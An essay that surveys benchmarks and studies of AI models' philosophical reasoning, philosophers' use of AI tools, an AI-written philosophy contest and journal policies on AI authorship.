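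The researchers used 856 pairs, from 255 positions, and compared the models with their main rater, Emery Cooper. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |

Random scores incur half of the possible penalty on average, so the average difference between two critiques of the same position must have been about 0.35. GPT-5's penalty was about 23% of that difference, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error, around 0.02, are too large to tell whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 was better, but both were clearly better than the older models.

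Cooper and colleagues had worried that companies might make models worse judges by training them to please users, which encourages sycophancy, or by making them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. But within each company, newer and larger models generally did better.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning mode made little difference here, although it has greatly improved models' performance in mathematics and programming. With reasoning mode on, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. For most models, the difference was small compared with the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train reasoning mode mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and that what models learn there doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

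The experiment's prompt also suggests a simpler explanation. The prompt told every model to think step by step, so even models without a reasoning mode wrote out some reasoning first. The experiment therefore compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* comes closer to comparing how models judge arguments with and without written reasoning. In a small test, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it wrote out its reasoning and 0.065 when it returned only a number. The open model Qwen 3.6-27B improved less, from 0.108 to 0.100. So some written reasoning seems to help a strong model judge arguments. Neither study shows how much a model would improve by practising on philosophical arguments as it now does on mathematics.

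### How far the experts agree

A model's error means little if the experts disagree with one another just as much. To check whether they do, Cooper and colleagues used a second measure, a weighted average of the differences between two raters' scores, with half the weight on the overall score and the rest on the other items. This measure gives higher values than the ranking error, and the two can't be compared.

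Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, rated 209 of the same critiques as Cooper. On those critiques, his scores differed from her first ratings by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other raters differed from her by 0.159 and 0.151, while GPT-5 again differed by more than 0.20 on the critiques they rated. The experts therefore agreed with Cooper more closely than GPT-5 did, though they were far from unanimous.

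The researchers also had four people rate the same 52 critiques independently, with two more rating some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. They were supposed to change a score only for a reason, not just because the others disagreed. The raters' individual scores from before the discussion differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, while GPT-5's scores differed by 0.169. This comparison favours the humans, because each rater's final scores are part of the average.

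Most large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critic. They usually disappeared once someone pointed out the other reading. In one case, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was but disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. This is direct evidence for the idea behind the dataset, but it is only one case.

Three large disagreements remained among the raters. One was over a criticism of the view that poverty doesn't limit people's freedom because only interference by others can. The critic imagines two people without legs, one born that way and one whose legs the government removed at birth, and finds it odd that only the second should count as unfree to walk. Some raters found this example much more convincing than others did, so their overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. They had to judge it by their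 own intuitions, and people's intuitions often match their opinions on the wider question.

Another example was about a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. A critic answered that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters' scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, depending on whether they thought the author must already have considered this obvious objection. They would have had less to disagree about if the author had discussed it.

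The raters all worked on the same project or were in contact with people who did, and the researchers accept that other raters might have produced different results. Cooper also gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so a high score mostly reflects agreement with her. She rechecked the ratings where she differed most from the best AI judges. This probably made her ratings more accurate, but it could also have raised the models' scores, because she had less reason to recheck mistakes that the models shared.

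### Substance or style?

A judge could do well on this dataset without following the arguments. The critiques by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones by the researchers are nearly always strong, so a program that gave high marks to the researchers' style would put many pairs in the right order. Raters couldn't see who had written a critique, but they could often tell when it was a model. The published rankings include only random scores as a baseline, so they don't show how well a program could do from length and style alone.

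*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides some evidence that at least one model was not using this shortcut. Cooper and colleagues measured how often Qwen gave a score of 0.9 or more to critiques that an expert had scored at 0.1 or less. Before any training on expert ratings, Qwen did this for 29% of the 58 bad critiques written by models and 10% of the 42 written by people. It seems to have overrated the kind of fluent, confident prose that it writes itself. But the researchers had picked some of these critiques because AI judges overrated them, so the 29% probably overstates how often Qwen would make this mistake with ordinary AI-written critiques.

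When the researchers had the critiques reworded, Qwen's scores barely changed, and its scores for Mandarin translations were usually similar too. So it was not relying on particular English phrases, but rewording can leave other cues in place, such as the order of the points and the amount of detail. A stricter test would keep the style and change the substance. For example, an expert could change one sentence of the good critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument so that the critique objected to the wrong premise, then check whether Qwen's score fell as much as experts' scores would.

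### Results for newer models

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined it with two other tests. The rated arguments make up 60% of the index. The project is a collaboration between Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

Another test, with 20% of the weight, checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, researchers might ask one copy of a model how likely it is that fish feel pain, and another copy how likely it is that both fish and insects do. For the answers to be consistent, the second probability can't be higher than the first. The index uses 567 such constraints that the researchers checked by hand. On Beebee's account of progress, much of the purpose of philosophy is to find and remove such inconsistencies. But a model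 with absurd opinions could pass this test if those opinions were consistent with each other.

The index runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for a perfect score on every test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first, with 73.6, and scores have risen steadily since late 2024. For the rated arguments, Epoch AI explains, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A higher score is therefore better, unlike with the error rates from 2025. The experts' ratings are noisy, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on them. If an ideal judge also scored 100 on the other two tests, its total would be

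0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Opus 5 was still well short of the limit on rated arguments. The researchers expect the best models to approach it around the middle of 2027, based on a rough extrapolation.

Error rates on the 2026 version of the dataset can be compared only roughly with the older ones. Opus 4.8's error of 0.050 is well below GPT-5's 0.080, but the two models judged different sets of critiques, and Opus 4.8's figure came from averaging three answers.

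Even a model that reached the limit would only have shown that it agrees with the experts as closely as their noisy ratings allow. If it noticed a flaw they had all missed, its score would fall. The test can therefore show that a model is approaching these experts' level, but not that it has passed it. To show that, researchers would have to take the critiques on which the model and the experts disagree most, have the experts read the model's reasons, and record how often they change their minds.

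Judging critiques is also different from writing them. Cooper and colleagues measure how well models write critiques by having one model write a new critique of a position and another model score it. The scoring model first sees the rubric and the experts' ratings of earlier critiques of that position. The researchers report that the scores are fairly accurate, but the index doesn't yet include them.

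### Decision problems with an answer key

The remaining fifth of the index comes from questions about decision problems like Newcomb's, in which a choice gives information about what someone else has predicted or will do. Oesterheld and other researchers introduced the dataset in 2024. According to Epoch AI, it now has 407 questions with correct answers and another 130 about which choices and theories a model favours.

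A single case can raise both kinds of question. Suppose a model plays a game against an exact copy of itself, and each must cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The copy will almost certainly make the same choice as the player, so cooperating indicates a score of 1 and defecting a score of 0, and the theory recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would cause the best outcome. The player's choice can't affect the copy's, and defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does (2 instead of 1, or 0 instead of −1), so it recommends defecting. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, but what each theory recommends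 here has a correct answer.

Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly, while guessing would give 40%. With so little room for improvement, the test can no longer distinguish between the best models. The score also shows that a model can be nearly perfect at working out what a philosophical theory implies, a skill similar to applying moral principles to cases, which other researchers test. The test's other 130 questions measure only what models prefer.

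Those preferences have changed as models improved. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* recounts that in the 2024 study, models that were better at decision theory and more capable in general were more likely to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. The largest group of philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 39%, would take both boxes. The models may have converged on the truth, which is one of several explanations the post considers. But models also learn from much of the same text, and training can change a model's answers without giving it any new argument.

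*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* demonstrates this with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The researchers trained it on versions of the game above, in groups of 16 answers, and rewarded each answer according to how many points it would earn against the other 15. Suppose eight of the answers cooperate and eight defect. A cooperating answer faces seven cooperators and eight defectors, and earns

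(7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ −0.07 points on average,

while a defecting answer faces eight cooperators and seven defectors, and earns

(8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07.

Training therefore favours defection and the reasoning that leads to it, even though each would end up with more if all 16 cooperated. When asked directly after training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On the 130 questions about preferences, 24 of its answers switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two switched the other way.

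The training was much simpler than what companies normally do, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. Even so, the effect makes agreement among models poor evidence for a philosophical view, unless someone can show that good reasons led the models to agree.

### Matching philosophers' opinions

Another way to compare models with philosophers is to give both the same survey. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) used an existing survey of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science about scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. Participants had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo play each of the 535 participants and rate the same statements. The prompts for physicists gave details such as field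 and years of experience, while the prompts for philosophers stated the person's own position on realism.

The model's average rating for a statement was fairly close to the humans' average, typically differing by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that the result for philosophers is less surprising, because the prompts had told the model what each philosopher believed.

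The averages also hide a large difference in how the ratings were distributed. The model's ratings clustered around the middle of its range, while human ratings were spread out or concentrated near one end of the scale. If half of a group rates a statement 0 and the other half rates it 100, a model that always answers 50 will match the average exactly but won't match anyone's actual rating. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found that the model's answers were more coherent than the humans', because it was less likely to agree with both realist and anti-realist statements. This coherence is only modestly impressive, since the model had just received a description of the person it was playing.

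Even if a model's answers perfectly matched philosophers' survey answers, that would not show philosophical skill. Philosophers split roughly into thirds on whether the teletransported traveller survives, and a program could reproduce that split by picking among the three answers at random. A model with better arguments than any philosopher might also reach conclusions that most philosophers reject, and its answers would then match the survey less closely.

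Cooper and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its error in ranking critiques was 0.158 (± 0.024), which random scores could have matched by luck. A model can therefore reproduce philosophers' average opinions fairly well but be almost unable to tell their good arguments from their bad ones.

The reasons models give for their opinions are more informative. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* describes an informal experiment in which five older models each answered the survey once. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took one box in Newcomb's problem. Gemini 1.5 took both, like the largest group of philosophers, but its reason was that one-boxers must assume the predictor's past prediction affects the present outcome, which it thought unlikely. Everyone agrees that it does, since the prediction determines whether the million dollars is in the box. GPT-4o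 accepted the psychological view of personal identity but said that the teletransported traveller dies because the new body is only a replica. On the psychological view, it shouldn't matter that the body is new. A survey would record only the answers, which are both respectable philosophical opinions, but a rater using Cooper and colleagues' rubric would mark down the reasoning.

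## What has AI contributed to actual philosophical work so far?

In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers at 14 American departments. None thought that models could reliably help with the intellectually demanding parts of their work. They generally thought that a model could be good at ranking objections and still be no help to a philosopher with a half-formed idea. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and philosophers with little or no experience of models tried GPT-4 during the interview, on a topic of their choice.

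Many of their complaints were that models were too neutral. Models set out every side of a question without defending any, and a user could easily talk them into contradicting themselves. One interviewee called them "cowardly". The philosophers also found models too servile. Models answered questions but asked none, so they were of little use to someone who couldn't yet say what the problem was. Many of the philosophers got their ideas from conversations with colleagues, who have their own views and may take a discussion in a direction nobody planned.

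Ye and colleagues call the missing qualities selfhood and initiative. Selfhood means having lasting views and memories and judging consistently from them. Initiative means setting and pursuing goals that may differ from the user's. They propose three roles for better models. An *Interlocutor* would have both qualities and would defend positions, remember earlier conversations, change its mind for good reasons and ask its own questions. A *Monitor* would have initiative but no fixed point of view. It might point out an approach that a philosopher had passed over while working, or ask why the argument started from one definition and not another. A *Respondent* would have a settled outlook but little initiative, so a philosopher could test a draft on a committed utilitarian, for example, to see what objections it raised.

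Some of these complaints are out of date. Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, and coding agents (models that write and run programs on a user's computer) can keep working on a long task without instructions for each step. MINT Lab's *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates* urges philosophers who write about AI to try them, because chatbots alone no longer give a good picture of how models are advancing. The 2024 interviewees wanted a colleague, but the successes that philosophers report in 2026 mostly come from using a model as an assistant. It searches, calculates or drafts for someone who already has the idea, and servility matters much less in that role.

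### What made the last neuron fire?

In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) set out to test chatbots and ended up proposing a new definition of cause. They used neuron diagrams, which the philosopher David Lewis popularised for studying causation. In these diagrams, a neuron fires when another stimulates it, unless a third blocks it.

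One of the most discussed diagrams has five neurons. C and A fire first. C stimulates D, which stimulates E, so E fires. A would have made B fire, and B would have made E fire, but C blocks B. Nearly everyone says that C caused E to fire and that A did not. Similarly, an assassin who shoots someone causes the death, even if a second assassin was ready to shoot and held back only because he saw the first one shoot.

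The simplest theory of causation gets this case wrong. It counts C as a cause of E if E would not have happened without C. But without C, nothing would have blocked B, and B would have made E fire anyway. Philosophers have proposed many repairs, and most of them doubt that any single definition will handle every case.

Vervoort and Nikolaev described 25 diagrams in words, some from a 2013 book by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall and some their own variations. They asked chatbots whether the last neuron fires and what causes it to fire or not. GPT-3.5 found the right causes in only one diagram. Other models did better:

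| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

GPT-4's results aren't strictly comparable with the rest, because the other three models had to answer briefly and name only the earliest causes. Those restrictions may also be why o3-mini did so badly. In a smaller test, replacing the letters with invented nouns didn't change the answers, so the models were probably not just repeating published discussions of these diagrams.

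Some of the mistakes had little to do with philosophy. One diagram has the same structure as a story in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. GPT-4 correctly worked out that the event that could have prevented the outcome, which corresponds to the boulder hitting the hiker, did not happen. But it then concluded that the outcome, which corresponds to the hiker surviving, did not happen either.

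To mark the answers, the researchers wanted one standard for all 25 diagrams, so they tried definitions until one fitted. On their definition, X is a cause of Y if Y would not have happened without X, holding fixed everything that X doesn't affect. When X fires and has more than one outgoing connection, the definition also requires finding the most direct route from X to Y, then imagining that X doesn't fire while keeping every block on the other routes, including any that X itself produced. In the five-neuron diagram, this means imagining that C doesn't fire but that B still can't. D doesn't fire either, so nothing stimulates E, and C counts as a cause. A doesn't count, because without A, C would still have made E fire.

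Vervoort and Nikolaev say that this result originated in their interaction with AI. That is true only in the sense that the chatbots gave them answers to grade. People chose the diagrams, constructed the definition and judged the answers. The judging was also partly circular. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with Paul and Hall's intuitive verdicts, or with the researchers' own verdicts on their variations, and the researchers had chosen their definition because it agreed with those same verdicts. They grant that the definition may look artificial, and it covers only diagrams that follow the simple rules above.

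A chatbot came closest to contributing to the theory when GPT-4 judged C to be a cause in another diagram, for which Paul and Hall give no final verdict. Under the current definition, C is not a cause, but Vervoort and Nikolaev describe a small amendment that would make the definition agree with GPT-4. They also suspect that people, perhaps even philosophers, would find it hard to match the chatbots' scores, but they did not test any people.

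### A commentary for a dollar

Takeshita and Matsuda (2026), in *AI哲学者* ("AI philosopher"), gave models a much larger share of the work. Their system takes a published philosophy paper and writes a commentary of 3,000 to 4,000 words on it for about one dollar. In each of four stages, a model writes, evaluates and revises a draft.

1. The model proposes five ideas for a commentary, scores them for relevance, originality, strength and significance, and develops the best one.
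2. It plans the commentary paragraph by paragraph.
3. It writes the first sentence of each paragraph, with notes on how to continue.
4. It writes the full text.

The researchers tested the system on their own paper so they could judge the commentaries in detail. The paper discusses thought experiments in which changing a small detail reverses people's intuitions. On their reading, Dennett would restrict the use of such thought experiments. They would rather keep using them and find out which intuition should take priority, perhaps by combining many intuitions or by asking AI systems for theirs. One commentary contained the objection that neither method yet gives a reason to treat the intuition it selects as authoritative. The objection is sensible, since most people could share the same mistaken intuition.

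In this case, people chose the paper and designed the procedure, while a model supplied the idea and the argument. The weak point is the evaluation, in which GPT-5.2 graded the commentaries with a rubric for philosophy papers and gave its own 85 or more out of 100. Takeshita and Matsuda worried that it might favour its own work, so they repeated the grading with GPT-5, which also ranked GPT-5.2's commentaries first. But models might share a bias towards a certain kind of prose, and in *LitReview Arena* an AI judge reversed the experts' ranking of human and AI drafts. When Takeshita and Matsuda read the commentaries themselves, they found the summaries hard to distinguish from a human researcher's, and the criticisms clear and well organised but sometimes not deep enough. They plan to have people grade the commentaries blind.

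The system also produced similar ideas each time. In all five of its runs, GPT-5.2 chose to criticise one of the paper's inferences. If that pattern holds, a hundred more runs would cost a hundred dollars and add few new ideas.

### Letting models describe themselves

Some philosophers use text written by models as material. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) asks what consciousness could be like for a chatbot, which has no body. An appendix contains model-written passages that attempt to evoke such a consciousness.

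The arguments in the main text are Shanahan's. For instance, he argues that nothing in a model's design forces its experience, if it has any, to be a series of isolated moments, which the psychologist William James compared to the spark of a glow-worm. The design might suggest this because a model produces its answer one token at a time, and someone could pause it for a year between two tokens without changing the answer. But each step takes in the conversation so far and is directed at the words to come, so the present moment could include some awareness of past and future, as it does for people.

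He says that descriptions of this kind can have only "poetic truth", meaning that they should ring true and survive some philosophical scrutiny. A passage by a model can meet that standard without reporting anything the model experienced. Reading the appendix as testimony would be a mistake, because models learned to write about consciousness from human authors, including James. Readers have to decide for themselves whether the models' images help.

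### Finding out what others have written

A more modest use of AI is finding relevant literature. In February 2026, *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* by Himmelreich and Meyer introduced PhilLit, a tool that runs on Claude. The user supplies a question, and PhilLit returns a 3,000- to 4,000-word overview of the debate with an annotated bibliography. The tool is free, but a review costs $9 to $13 for users who pay Anthropic by usage. Like the Monitor that Ye and colleagues imagined, PhilLit shows a philosopher the range of existing positions, but it does so only on request.

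PhilLit searches academic sources such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and PhilPapers, an index of philosophical publications. It then checks each title, author, year and page range against bibliographic databases and deletes whatever it can't confirm. This should prevent made-up references, which were common when philosophers asked a chatbot for a reading list, but PhilLit could still cite a real paper for a view that the paper rejects. At the launch, Himmelreich and Meyer had no results on how accurate or complete the reviews were, and said so. They were recruiting philosophers for two studies, in which experts would assess reviews on topics they knew well.

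When Daily Nous asked ChatGPT how its readers would react to the tool, ChatGPT predicted curiosity and cautious optimism, along with doubts about reliability and hidden bias (*An AI Analyzes Philosophers' Discussion of AI*, 2026). Many of the first commenters instead argued about why anyone does philosophy. Alexei Kazakov asked whether a novelist would want an AI tool to read fiction for them. He also called ChatGPT's output as a writing collaborator "irredeemable garbage" and said he would have no interest in it even if it were good. David Wallace replied that nobody would object to such a tool in cancer research. He argued that people should judge AI by its results if the purpose of philosophical research is to increase collective understanding, but shouldn't use it if the purpose is to become better people. Richard Chappell loves writing and discussing philosophy but not searching the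 literature, which he would happily leave to a capable AI system.

Kaufman has a related complaint about philosophers who could talk to dozens of colleagues but prefer to sit alone with Claude or ChatGPT. The 2024 interviews give this some support, since many philosophers found the problems they work on through conversation. A philosopher who saves a week of searching by using these tools could spend it talking to colleagues, but nobody has measured whether users do.

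### Formulas and drafts

William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Forethought, reports one of the largest benefits. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he discussed his "saturation view" in population ethics, which holds that variety is valuable in itself and that further copies of the same type of life add less and less value. According to Wiblin's summary, MacAskill credits ChatGPT Pro with an "enormous uplift" in formal philosophy because it let him formalise parts of the theory that needed mathematics beyond his training.

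A simple example shows what the theory is for. Suppose that each new copy of a life counts half as much as the one before. The total for any number of copies is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … < 2,

so a trillion identical lives that are barely worth living would count for less than two such lives at full value. An enormous population of similar, drab lives could therefore never outweigh a varied population of excellent ones. The halving is only an illustration. A full theory also has to say how alike two lives are and what happens when the differences between them are small, and that is where the mathematics gets harder.

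MacAskill supplied the idea, and the model helped him turn it into mathematics. A mathematician or a proof checker could verify that the formulas have the consequences he wants, although no calculation will show that variety is valuable in itself. Verification is especially important here because the mathematics was beyond his training, so he was less likely to notice a mistake.

In July 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article under the name of Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, knowing that Claude had written most of it. This is the closest an AI system has come to receiving credit for central arguments. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments,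 corrected errors and approved the drafts. Claude did the rest, presumably including some of the arguments.

The article's acknowledgments mention the use of Claude. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), explains that the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow AI systems as authors. She describes the article as wholly AI-written, but by Goldstein's account that overstates Claude's share. The editor presented the publication as an experiment, and according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, the journal has since barred such articles. Acceptance as an experiment is weaker evidence of quality than ordinary acceptance, because the editors may have accepted the article to see what would happen.

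After this kind of collaboration, it is hard to say who contributed what. Licon (2026), in *Have Pen, Laptop, and ChatGPT, Will Publish*, gives ChatGPT particular roles in his writing and calls the result neither purely human nor AI-written. An author who has revised a model's suggestion ten times may come to remember it as their own. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, addresses this problem by documenting how he developed his article in dialogue with AI and giving a procedure for reproducing it. With a complete record, a reader could see whether a distinction first appeared in the author's prompts or the model's replies.

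Clay and Ontiveros are building Pensatura, which Clay (2026) describes in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*. In the working prototype, AI systems investigate sources, develop arguments and examine objections. Pensatura stores each argument with its premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, so that the premises or that claim can be challenged in later inquiries. Lean checks the arguments that the system has formalised. For now, Pensatura handles only philosophical questions about AI research.

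### The attempts nobody describes

These reports come from people who chose to use a model and then chose to write about it. They can describe what the model did, but none has a comparison group to show what would have happened without the model. MacAskill might have got as far by working with a mathematician, and Goldstein might have written a better article alone.

People also have more reason to write about a success than a failure. Suppose 1,000 philosophers try to get a new argument out of a model and 20 succeed. If half of those 20 write about it, but only 1% of the other 980 do, readers will see ten successes and about ten failures. They might conclude that the method works half the time, when it works 2% of the time.

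Strohmaier (2026) notes in *AI for Philosophy* that journals receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality. He still expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research, which would make philosophy depend more on money for computing. The poor submissions don't refute his prediction, since careless authors submit weak papers with or without AI. But an estimate of how often AI improves philosophical work should include them along with MacAskill's theory.

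Researchers could design a fair comparison without much difficulty. Each philosopher would choose two problems of similar difficulty, and a coin toss would decide which one they work on with a model. Other philosophers would rate the papers blind, and the researchers would count the problems each participant gave up on.

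## What can contests and journals show about AI-written philosophy?

Philosophers who describe their own experiments with AI don't report most of their failures. Contest organisers and journal editors see every submission, and people other than the author judge the work. A prize or an acceptance could therefore be better evidence of what AI can do than an author's own account, but how much better depends on the contest's or journal's rules.

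### A prize for AI-written essays

In 2026 Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, of the National University of Singapore, launched the AI Philosophy Competition with funding from Forethought. They want to gauge AI's philosophical abilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community", according to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*.

The *AI Philosophy Competition* announcement allowed each entrant to submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, though people could give it some guidance. Entrants had to report how they produced each essay. The top three prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can divide another $5,000 among entrants with creative methods. The first twelve judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, who works on ethics and decision theory. Results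 are due at the end of January 2027.

The reports on method may be more useful than the ranking. One reader of the announcement wondered whether the winners would rely on workarounds for weaknesses that AI companies will soon fix anyway, or on general ways of making models better at philosophy. If the best essays all came from people who had several models attack each draft, others could try that procedure on new questions. But the judges have to trust the reports. An entrant who gave the model its central idea halfway through a conversation might describe this as "some guidance". Complete records of the kind that Loi recommends would let the judges check what the entrant contributed.

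### What a winning essay would mean

Somebody will win first prize even if all the entries are poor, so the judges' comments will matter more than their ranking. If several judges say that an essay changed their minds about a problem they work on, that essay alone would refute the claim that AI-written philosophy is never worth a specialist's time.

If an AI-written essay won a contest, that would not show how often models write essays that good, because entrants could generate as many drafts as they liked and submit the best. If the quality of a model's drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or better than 99% of what the model writes. Entrants can't pick out the best draft perfectly, but even if their opinions correlate only 0.5 with the judges', the draft they choose will on average be 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 standard deviations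 above the model's average, or better than almost 90% of its drafts. Human authors discard drafts too, but hardly anyone writes 100 complete papers to submit one.

The judges also know that AI wrote the essays, which could bias them in either direction. They may be prejudiced against AI writing, which blind ratings are meant to prevent, or they may be so surprised that a machine wrote a decent essay that they praise work they would reject from a colleague. The competition has no human essays, so nobody will know what the same judges would have thought of a good paper by a lecturer.

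Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher who runs a widely read blog about the profession, raises another problem in a post also called *AI Philosophy Competition*. He thinks the judges are good but lean towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect models to do better. Two of them, Branden Fitelson and Kenny Easwaran, are known for formal epistemology, which uses probability theory to study belief and evidence.

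A winning essay on grief or on how to read Kant would be more surprising than one built around a theorem, which would mostly confirm what AI's record in mathematics already suggests. Technical judges do have the advantage that, in their own fields, a polished essay with an invalid step is unlikely to fool them.

### Turning the contest into an experiment

The smallest change that would help is to add human essays. The organisers could invite 20 philosophers to compete for the same prizes with new essays of the same length, then remove all the names and mix these essays with 20 by AI. The judges would score each essay on a fixed scale and afterwards guess who or what wrote it. If they nearly always guessed correctly, the scores would not count as blind ratings, whatever the organisers had intended. If scores typically vary by one point from essay to essay, chance alone would produce a difference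 between the two averages of about

1 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32 points,

so a test of this size could reveal a large gap between AI and human essays but not a small one.

The organisers could also stop entrants from picking their best draft by asking them to submit a procedure, meaning the prompts and any software. The organisers would run it once on questions that nobody had seen before the deadline and send every resulting essay to the judges. This would measure the procedure's typical output and prevent people from supplying the thesis themselves. The human authors would get the same questions. If the organisers took some of the questions from ethics, aesthetics and the history of philosophy, and recruited specialists to judge the answers, they would also address Leiter's objection.

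It is too late to do all this with the 2026 entries, but Goodsell and Thornley could still ask a second panel to compare the winning essays with unpublished human drafts, without telling it which are which.

### What journals allow

Journals already have much of what the competition lacks, since referees at most leading philosophy journals don't know who wrote a paper and compare it with the many human papers they have read. But a journal's AI policy determines which AI-written papers its referees see and whether anyone knows that AI wrote them.

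*Ethics*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, will not consider a paper with an AI system as an author or co-author, because authors must take responsibility for their claims and an AI system can't (Daily Nous, *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, 2025). Under the policy, authors may include AI-generated content if they disclose which tools they used and how. An author who gets an objection from ChatGPT may need to find and cite whoever first made it, since the model could have learned it from a philosopher's work. Other things being equal, the editors prefer papers whose ideas came from the author. Reviewers may not use AI to write any part of a report or base their assessment on an AI summary.

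Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief, said in the comments that an author who uses ChatGPT to edit a clumsy sentence is not plagiarizing. Another philosopher asked about a paper that lists an AI system as co-author because the system checked an argument too complex for any human to follow. Portmore confirmed that *Ethics* could not publish it.

The Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal has a stricter rule, set out in *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines*. Authors must confirm that they have not used generative AI for a paper's content, style or citations, and the journal may publicly retract an article if it later finds that they did.

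*Philosophy & Public Affairs* barred AI-authored content in August 2026, soon after publishing the article that Goldstein wrote with Claude. *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre, 2026) quotes a statement by Seth Lazar, an associate editor, who said that journals spread new knowledge and also identify talented researchers. Lazar argued that researchers have many other ways to share knowledge but few ways to show that they are talented. Goldstein had said that his goal was to discover "new, important truths" and that using AI well leads to more of them.

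Lazar and Goldstein could both be right, because an AI-written article might contain an important truth and still reveal little about the talent of the person who submitted it. Lazar's argument would justify a ban even if models wrote excellent philosophy. So if the journal never publishes another AI-written article, that won't be evidence that models can't write publishable ones.

### Does it matter who wrote it?

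In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the researchers behind the Dennett experiment, gave a different reason for journals to reject AI-written papers. He agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and can't check every detail outside their specialty, so they also need what he calls evidence about evidence, or signs that a text is worth reading carefully. A journal's reputation is one such sign, and in the post that Daily Nous discusses, he argues that expert human authorship is another.

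Schwitzgebel's argument depends on two claims. One is that human experts think better than models and choose their words with a sensitivity to the subject that they may not be aware of. The other is that approving a model's text is no substitute for writing one's own, because it is easy to agree with the text and accept a word that is only roughly right. He doesn't want a blanket rejection of AI in philosophical writing.

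Several commenters recognised the problem from their own reading. They used to keep trying when a passage by a human author was hard to follow, because they assumed the author had meant something, but with a passage by a model they couldn't tell whether there was anything to understand. Easwaran recalled a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had used AI to generate about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading.

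Dale Miller replied that once *Ethics* has accepted a paper, the acceptance is such strong evidence of quality that it matters much less whether a human wrote it. A commenter called "Grumpy Logician" answered that published papers vary greatly in quality, even in some top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees have.

Invented figures can show when each of them is right. Suppose 30% of human submissions and 5% of AI submissions are good, and referees accept 80% of good papers. Ordinary referees also accept 10% of bad papers, while very strict ones accept only 1%.

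| Share of papers that are good | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 30% | 5% |
| Accepted by ordinary referees | 77% | 30% |
| Accepted by very strict referees | 97% | 81% |

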